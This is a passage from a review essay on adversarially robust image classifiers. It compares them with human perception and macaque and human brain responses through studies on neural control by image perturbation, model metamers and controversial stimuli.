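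The 21 sites were about a tenth as sensitive as single units near the output of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units in two robust networks. On average, a perturbation of length 4 was enough to make a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to pictures from its most preferred one. At length 10, the perturbed pictures produced an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most preferred category. Yet the perturbed pictures usually didn't look like that category, so people can't tell what a site will respond to just by naming what they see.

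The sites responded even to perturbations of length 1, which people could not reliably detect in the test described earlier. Guo and colleagues had tailored the perturbations to one monkey's neurons but tested detection in people, whose own neurons may not have responded, so the results don't show that the brain registers changes people can't notice. To explain how perception could seem stable when such neurons are so sensitive, they suggest that either recognition is less robust than researchers believe or some later process corrects the errors.

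In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to steer several neural sites at once in three macaques. They aimed to shift the sites' joint activity in a chosen direction, for example by exciting one site without affecting its neighbours. They recorded responses to more than 10,000 photographs, fitted a robust ResNet-50 to those responses overnight, and recorded responses to perturbed photographs the next day. One site that normally fired between 54 and 294 times per second averaged 514 for the perturbed images.

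The typical shift in the chosen direction was 2.7 standard deviations of normal activity, about two and a half times as large as the unintended shift in other directions. The model had predicted larger effects and fewer side effects than the researchers recorded. They describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible and suggest that many patterns of IT activity may correspond to the same percept. They judged the visibility of the changes by looking at the pictures themselves, and did not test whether people or monkeys could notice them. Their formula for the attack also limits side effects on other neurons but not how much the pixels change.

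### Predicting a neuron and controlling it

The two monkey studies above used only robust models to compute the perturbations. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a robust ResNet-50 with a standard one on recording sites in face-selective parts of IT. The two models predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each model to alter ten photographs in 11 steps, from a version meant to suppress a site's response to one meant to excite it, and recorded the monkey's responses the next day.

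The average correlation between the intended and recorded responses over five sites was 0.855 for images from the robust model and 0.470 for images from the standard model. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308, respectively. The researchers also made images that one model predicted would excite a site and the other predicted would suppress it. For these images, only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses. It looked to the researchers as if the robust model changed the outlines of faces, while the standard model changed textures such as hair and fur.

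Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, summarises an extension of the work to five macaques and ten networks, which gave a similar result. Most of the networks predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well, but adversarially trained ones could consistently control the neurons. Reznik and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Prince and others as finding stronger control with adversarially trained models than with non-robust ones.

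Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain how a model can predict a neuron's responses well and still fail to control them. A typical model multiplies each image feature by a weight and adds up the results. Fine detail varies little between natural photographs, so a large error in its weight barely affects the predictions. But an attack on the model changes the picture in the direction of the weights, including the wrong ones.

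Suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse feature, whose standard deviation across photographs is 1. The fitted model correctly gives that feature a weight of 1, but it also gives a weight of 5 to a fine feature with a standard deviation of 0.01. On ordinary photographs, the model's predictions still correlate with the neuron's responses at 0.999. If an attacker moves the picture a distance of 1 in the direction of the weights, the coarse feature changes by 0.2 and the fine one by 0.98. The model predicts a rise of 5.1, but the neuron's response rises by only 0.2.

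This resembles the narrow direction in the theory of Ilyas and colleagues, except that their narrow direction helps to tell the classes apart. In this example, the neuron ignores the direction, and the weight on it is an error that ordinary photographs don't expose. Wang, Prince and colleagues report that models which fail at control tend to produce fine-grained changes, and that some of these models can still predict which images from other models will work. The standard model may therefore contain the right cue but give too much weight to wrong ones. That would also explain why its perturbations have so little effect on people, although the researchers' theory concerns models fitted to neurons and they did not test it on people's answers.

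### Predictions for human brain regions

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures human brain activity by tracking blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used existing fMRI recordings from four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs. They fitted models to three brain regions that respond most strongly to faces, bodies and scenes. The people saw only unaltered photographs, so the study has only the models' predictions for the perturbed ones.

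Perturbations of length 5, which pilot tests suggested people could not detect, greatly changed the predictions of standard models. The same noise in shuffled order had almost no effect on them. The predictions of robust models changed much less. Perturbations computed on one standard model had little effect on another, although both models predicted the recorded responses about equally well. Perturbations computed on robust models transferred better, especially to other robust models.

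McNeal and Ratan Murty then increased the perturbations until each model's prediction changed by a set amount. Robust models required larger perturbations, which altered the pictures in ways that made sense. Perturbations meant to raise the predicted response of the face region made things look more like faces, while those meant to raise the scene region's predicted response turned people into parts of the background. Standard models required such small perturbations that the pictures looked unchanged.

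McNeal and Ratan Murty treat the fragility of standard models as a departure from the brain because they assume that a change people can't see shouldn't alter the brain's response. The monkey recordings cast doubt on that assumption, because IT sites responded to perturbations of length 1. A voxel covers many neurons and may be steadier than a single recording site, but this would have to be confirmed by recording. McNeal and Ratan Murty present their images as predictions for future experiments. Such experiments are feasible. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) describes an fMRI study in which people viewed images generated with a neural network, and the images reliably activated the intended regions.

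### The same cue at two budgets

A feature that is robust at one perturbation budget can be non-robust at a larger one. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo based their main results on a model that had learned to resist perturbations of length 3, so it had to rely largely on features that survive them. An attack of length 30 can reverse many of those features, which makes them useful but non-robust at that budget, by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. Reversing them also changes what people say they see, so people can perceive them, and being non-robust at a given budget doesn't make a feature incomprehensible.

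Ilyas and colleagues could reply that a budget of 30 is too large for their theory, which assumes that people give the same label after every permitted change. That is a fair reply, but researchers then have to check the assumption on people for each budget, using perturbations from robust models as well as standard ones. Researchers who tested only perturbations from the standard model would have concluded that people's labels are stable at that budget.

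We can't infer from the large effects on people's labels what happens at a perturbation length of 3, the limit for the relabelled Restricted ImageNet photographs. At about that length, the perturbations that Veerabadran and colleagues computed on standard models barely changed people's choices. Repeating their side-by-side comparison with perturbations from a robust model would show whether the choice of cue matters as much when the change is that small.

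## Images on which robust models and people disagree

Perturbations made with robust models can change what people see, but this requires only a partial match between the models and human vision. Agreement on ordinary photographs doesn't establish a full match either. If two networks each match people's labels on 95% of a set of photographs, they must agree with each other on at least 90% of them, even if they use different cues. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives an example of how the cues could differ. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could learn to tell pets from wild animals by traces of the camera, and might even be more accurate than a network that uses the animals' appearance.

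Comparisons with brain activity and similarity judgements can also fail to distinguish between models when the stimuli are not chosen to separate them. Skrill (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness*, found that standard and robust models of hearing make nearly identical predictions of people's brain responses to natural sounds. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) reports that six models of face perception made similar predictions for randomly chosen faces, but clearly different ones for faces the researchers selected to separate the models.

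Slightly perturbed photographs are a weak test of a robust model because adversarial training teaches it to label them correctly. They also reveal only one type of error, in which the model's answer changes when a person's would not. They miss the opposite error, in which a person's answer would change but the model's does not. A program that labels every image "cat" never makes the first error, but it labels trucks as cats.

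### Different images that a model treats as the same

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) reports a search for the second type of error. In colour vision, metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same because they have the same effect on the eye's colour receptors, such as yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green light. A model metamer of a photograph x is a different image x′ that produces almost the same activity as x at some stage of a network.

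To make one, Feather and colleagues started with random noise and changed its pixels step by step to minimise

‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖,

where f_l is the activity at stage l. Later stages receive only this activity, so they also respond to the two images in almost the same way. The researchers kept an image only if its activity matched the photograph's far better than a random photograph's would, and if the network gave both the same label. Ilyas and colleagues had used a similar calculation to rebuild images from a robust model's features, but they tested the results on networks, whereas Feather and colleagues showed theirs to people.

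Participants only had to recognise the object in each metamer, choosing from 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Requiring the metamer to be indistinguishable from the photograph would be too strict, because people notice many things that a network trained only to classify objects can discard. Each experiment had about 20 participants.

Metamers from early stages closely resembled the photographs. People were less accurate on metamers from later stages, and close to chance on those from the last stages of all ten ordinary networks in the first two experiments. Many of these late metamers looked like noise, and people's answers showed no reliable pattern. Networks trained without labels and networks trained to depend less on texture gave similar results.

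Adversarial training made the metamers significantly more recognisable in all five vision models tested, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. Metamers from the late stages were still harder to recognise than photographs. People chose from 16 categories, which probably inflated their scores because they may still have been able to guess the right category from a badly distorted picture. Feather and colleagues also added a rule favouring smooth images when searching for metamers of a standard network. This helped, but less than adversarial training did.

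Among robust models, the more robust ones did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 26 models, some adversarially trained and some not, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, mostly because the adversarially trained models differed from the rest as a group. Across a separate set of 25 adversarially trained models, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of the network AlexNet. One blurred its internal signals before reducing their resolution, and the other began with a stage modelled on the visual cortex. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised metamers from the first much more easily.

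When people could not recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems specific to that network. Metamers from adversarially trained models were easier for other networks to recognise, which suggests that adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities.

If so, metamers made for several networks at once should be more recognisable. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) by switching between networks during the search. Sets of convolutional networks, robust or not, produced recognisable metamers even from late stages. Robust transformers produced natural-looking images that scored low on recognisability. But Lukas and colleagues scored the images using other networks and image-quality measures, so we don't know whether people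 would agree.

A model can also pass the metamer test without recognising anything. If a program just copies its input, its only metamer of a photograph is the photograph itself, which people recognise easily.

### Setting two models against each other

Golan and colleagues developed a test that can reveal both types of error. A controversial stimulus is an image to which two models confidently give different labels. To make one that model A labels "3" and model B labels "7", they started with random noise and followed the gradient to increase

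min{ p_A(3 | x), 1 − p_A(7 | x), p_B(7 | x), 1 − p_B(3 | x) }.

This score is high only if A detects a 3 and no 7, and B detects a 7 and no 3. The formula has four terms because Golan and colleagues modified the models so they could detect several digits in an image, or none.

Unlike an ordinary adversarial attack, this method doesn't depend on the true class staying the same, because when two models give incompatible answers, at least one must be wrong. Both can be wrong, and in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), an interview about this research, Kriegeskorte says that researchers usually find that all their current models are wrong.

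In the first experiment, 30 people saw 720 controversial images made with nine models that classify handwritten digits, and 100 ordinary digits. For each image, they rated how likely it was to contain each of the ten digits. The second experiment used seven CIFAR-10 models. Two groups of 30 people each rated 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary photographs.

Images that two standard networks classified differently usually looked meaningless to people. When one of the two digit models had been trained on adversarial perturbations of limited Euclidean length, the images contained traces of digits, and people's answers tended to match that model's. The digit model that best predicted people's ratings was a generative one, which learns separately how images of each digit vary and then chooses the digit that best accounts for the image. For CIFAR-10, the best predictor was a hybrid model that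 learns both to label images and to estimate how plausible they are, followed by the two adversarially trained networks. No model predicted a participant's ratings as well as the other participants' average did.

The models' ranking as predictors of human judgments depended on the type of image. On the controversial CIFAR-10 images alone, the hybrid and the adversarially trained networks did not differ significantly. On ordinary photographs, the best predictor was a standard network pretrained on ImageNet. Researchers who tested only photographs would therefore have picked a different model as the most human-like.

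### A thousand images that divide robust models

Reznik and colleagues reported that controversial images made with two robust models often showed nothing people could recognise. Such images reveal little about the boundaries between categories, because classifiers aren't trained to reject meaningless shapes. For their 2026 experiment, Reznik and colleagues wanted images that robust models disagreed on but that people could still sort consistently.

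They used the image generator BigGAN, which makes each picture from a list of random numbers and a choice of classes. For two classifiers f and g with target classes A and B, they searched for the BigGAN input that minimises

−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x),

where x is the resulting picture. This is close to zero only when f is almost certain of A and g is almost certain of B. The search tried 22 inputs at a time and gradually moved towards the ones that worked best, for up to 500 rounds. It could also adjust how much of each class BigGAN mixed into the picture, for example by blending a lion with a golden retriever.

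The four classifiers were high-performing robust ImageNet models, two convolutional networks and two transformers, all trained with ε = 4. The classes were four animals and four vehicles. Reznik and colleagues kept three pictures for each combination of the six model pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, for a total of 1,008 pictures (6 × 56 × 3).

Sixty people then judged 168 pictures each, and every picture got ten judgements. Participants chose between the two target classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They had no time limit and did not know that the labels came from models. The table shows how often each model's prediction matched people's choices on the 504 pictures made to target it.

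| Model | Robust accuracy at ε = 4 | Match with people's choices (95% interval) | Score including confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% (47.3–55.3) | 0.102 |
| ViT-B | 49.7% | 48.6% (44.5–52.4) | 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% (46.7–54.8) | 0.148 |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% (45.3–53.3) | 0.074 |

None of the four did significantly better or worse than chance. A participant's choice matched the majority vote of the other nine people who saw the same picture 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so most of the pictures weren't ambiguous to people.

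The models did no better on the images people found clearest. When all ten participants chose the same class, the models matched that choice 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When a participant was certain, the models matched that participant's choice 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority vote of other people matched it at least 92.6% of the time.

The last column of the table gives a score from −1 to 1 that also accounts for how confident the model and the person were. It was reliably above zero only for the two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L. Predictions based on other people's answers scored 0.736 over all 1,008 pictures, so even these two networks corresponded only weakly with people.

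### Was chance agreement built into the design?

The two models targeted by a picture always predict opposite answers, so each human choice matches exactly one of them. This design means the four percentages must average about 50%, as they do, but individual models can score higher or lower.

Reznik and colleagues checked this with a simulation. For each model, they assumed that people's choices followed its category preferences, with as much variation between people as in the real experiment, and simulated answers for the same 1,008 pictures. That model matched the simulated people 85.5% to 87.9% of the time on the pictures targeting it, so the other three would have to average about 38%. No model stood out in this way in the real experiment.

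So if any of the four models had shared people's category boundaries, the experiment could have shown it. The result of about 50% means that when two of these models conflicted, people agreed with each about equally often. It doesn't mean that robust models have learned nothing about human categories, or that they misclassify half of all images. If two of the models had shared people's boundaries, the search should not have found images that those two classified differently and people classified confidently.

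### Models that the search did not target

A search for a model's mistakes can exaggerate how different the model is from people. Reznik and colleagues therefore tested each of the four models on the pictures made with the other three. Agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. Much of the disagreement on pictures made with a given model must therefore be specific to that model, which fits what Feather and colleagues found with metamers. All four models still predicted people's choices less well than other people did.

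The researchers then tested 17 other robust ImageNet models that had not been used to make or choose the pictures. Their agreement with individual participants ranged from 60.7% to 73.2% and averaged 67.3%. Participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, a difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 11.9 to 16.0). Because this analysis compared the models with individuals, the gap can't be due to comparing them with an average that no real person matches.

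This comparison may still put the models at a disadvantage. Reznik and colleagues chose pictures that divided robust networks, and the 17 models are also robust networks, many with similar designs. These models agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time. The researchers did not also select for pictures that divided people, which would have lowered the agreement between participants. The 14-point gap therefore applies to these pictures and could be smaller for a set chosen differently.

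More robust models were not better aligned with people. Reznik and colleagues compared both measures of alignment with each model's size, accuracy on ordinary photographs and accuracy under attack. The six rank correlations ranged from −0.312 to 0.147, and none was statistically significant. With only 17 models, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to be significant, so the experiment could have missed a modest relationship. Because all the models were robust, the experiment also doesn't show whether adversarial training brings a model closer to people than ordinary training does. Earlier results from Golan and colleagues suggest that it does.

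The forced choice also limits what we can conclude about cues. Some pictures were hard to recognise, and participants couldn't answer "neither". They may have agreed based on something simple, such as colour, as people could when matching the golden blob to "bagel". The models' answers still didn't follow whatever led people to agree. Because the pictures differ in many ways at once, the models may have used cues that people don't use, or weighted the same cues differently.

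### No comparable search on a person

A person might also do badly if someone could search for images that particular person gets wrong. Reznik and colleagues cite Kriegeskorte's earlier suggestion that every brain may have its own adversarial vulnerabilities, which stay hidden because we can't compute a brain's gradient. They accept that their experiment can't rule this out. If it is true, the near-chance results on targeted images might reflect something people and networks share.

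Feather and colleagues consider the same possibility for metamers. They argue against it mainly because adversarial training and changes to a network's design greatly reduced its peculiarities, so a system can recognise objects with fewer of them. This shows that brains need not have such peculiarities, but they could still have them.

Some experiments come closer to running an adversarial search on a person. Wei and colleagues, for example, created images of digits meant to make two particular people disagree. A network trained on one person's answers predicted that person's choices only about 5 percentage points better than a network trained on everyone's answers. Individual differences may be small, or a few hundred answers may be too few for a network to learn them.

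In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) adjusted images according to each participant's answers. They altered photographs in 18 ways derived from a robust ResNet-50 and, for each way, searched for the smallest change the participant could detect. The computer made the change smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake. All eight participants completed the search. It measured whether they noticed a change, not whether they would categorise the image differently, and it covered few of the ways an image can change. In the monkey experiments, researchers adapted images to an individual animal's neurons but did not look for mistakes in the animal's judgements.

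The results for the 17 further models depend less on this objection, because nobody targeted either those models or the participants.

### Outside the training budget, and inside it

BigGAN's pictures aren't small alterations of particular photographs, so adversarial training didn't guarantee how the four models would classify them. Reznik and colleagues agree that their results don't show a failure of robustness in this technical sense. But people could classify most of the pictures consistently, so human categories cover some images for which adversarial training doesn't constrain a model's classifications.

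Robust models and people can also disagree when perturbations stay within the budget. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes that altered an image's class for human labellers but not for robust models. Some of those models had been mathematically proven to keep the same answer under any perturbation of that size, so they were guaranteed to be wrong on these images, where the answer should have changed.

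Tramèr and colleagues attribute this disagreement to features in standard datasets that are too robust. Such a feature predicts the class of the original images but stays the same when an image is altered so that people see a different class. A model that relies on it will resist ordinary attacks but also miss these alterations. They found that defences against ordinary attacks make models less accurate on images altered in this way, so training a model to ignore more changes can make it agree less with people.
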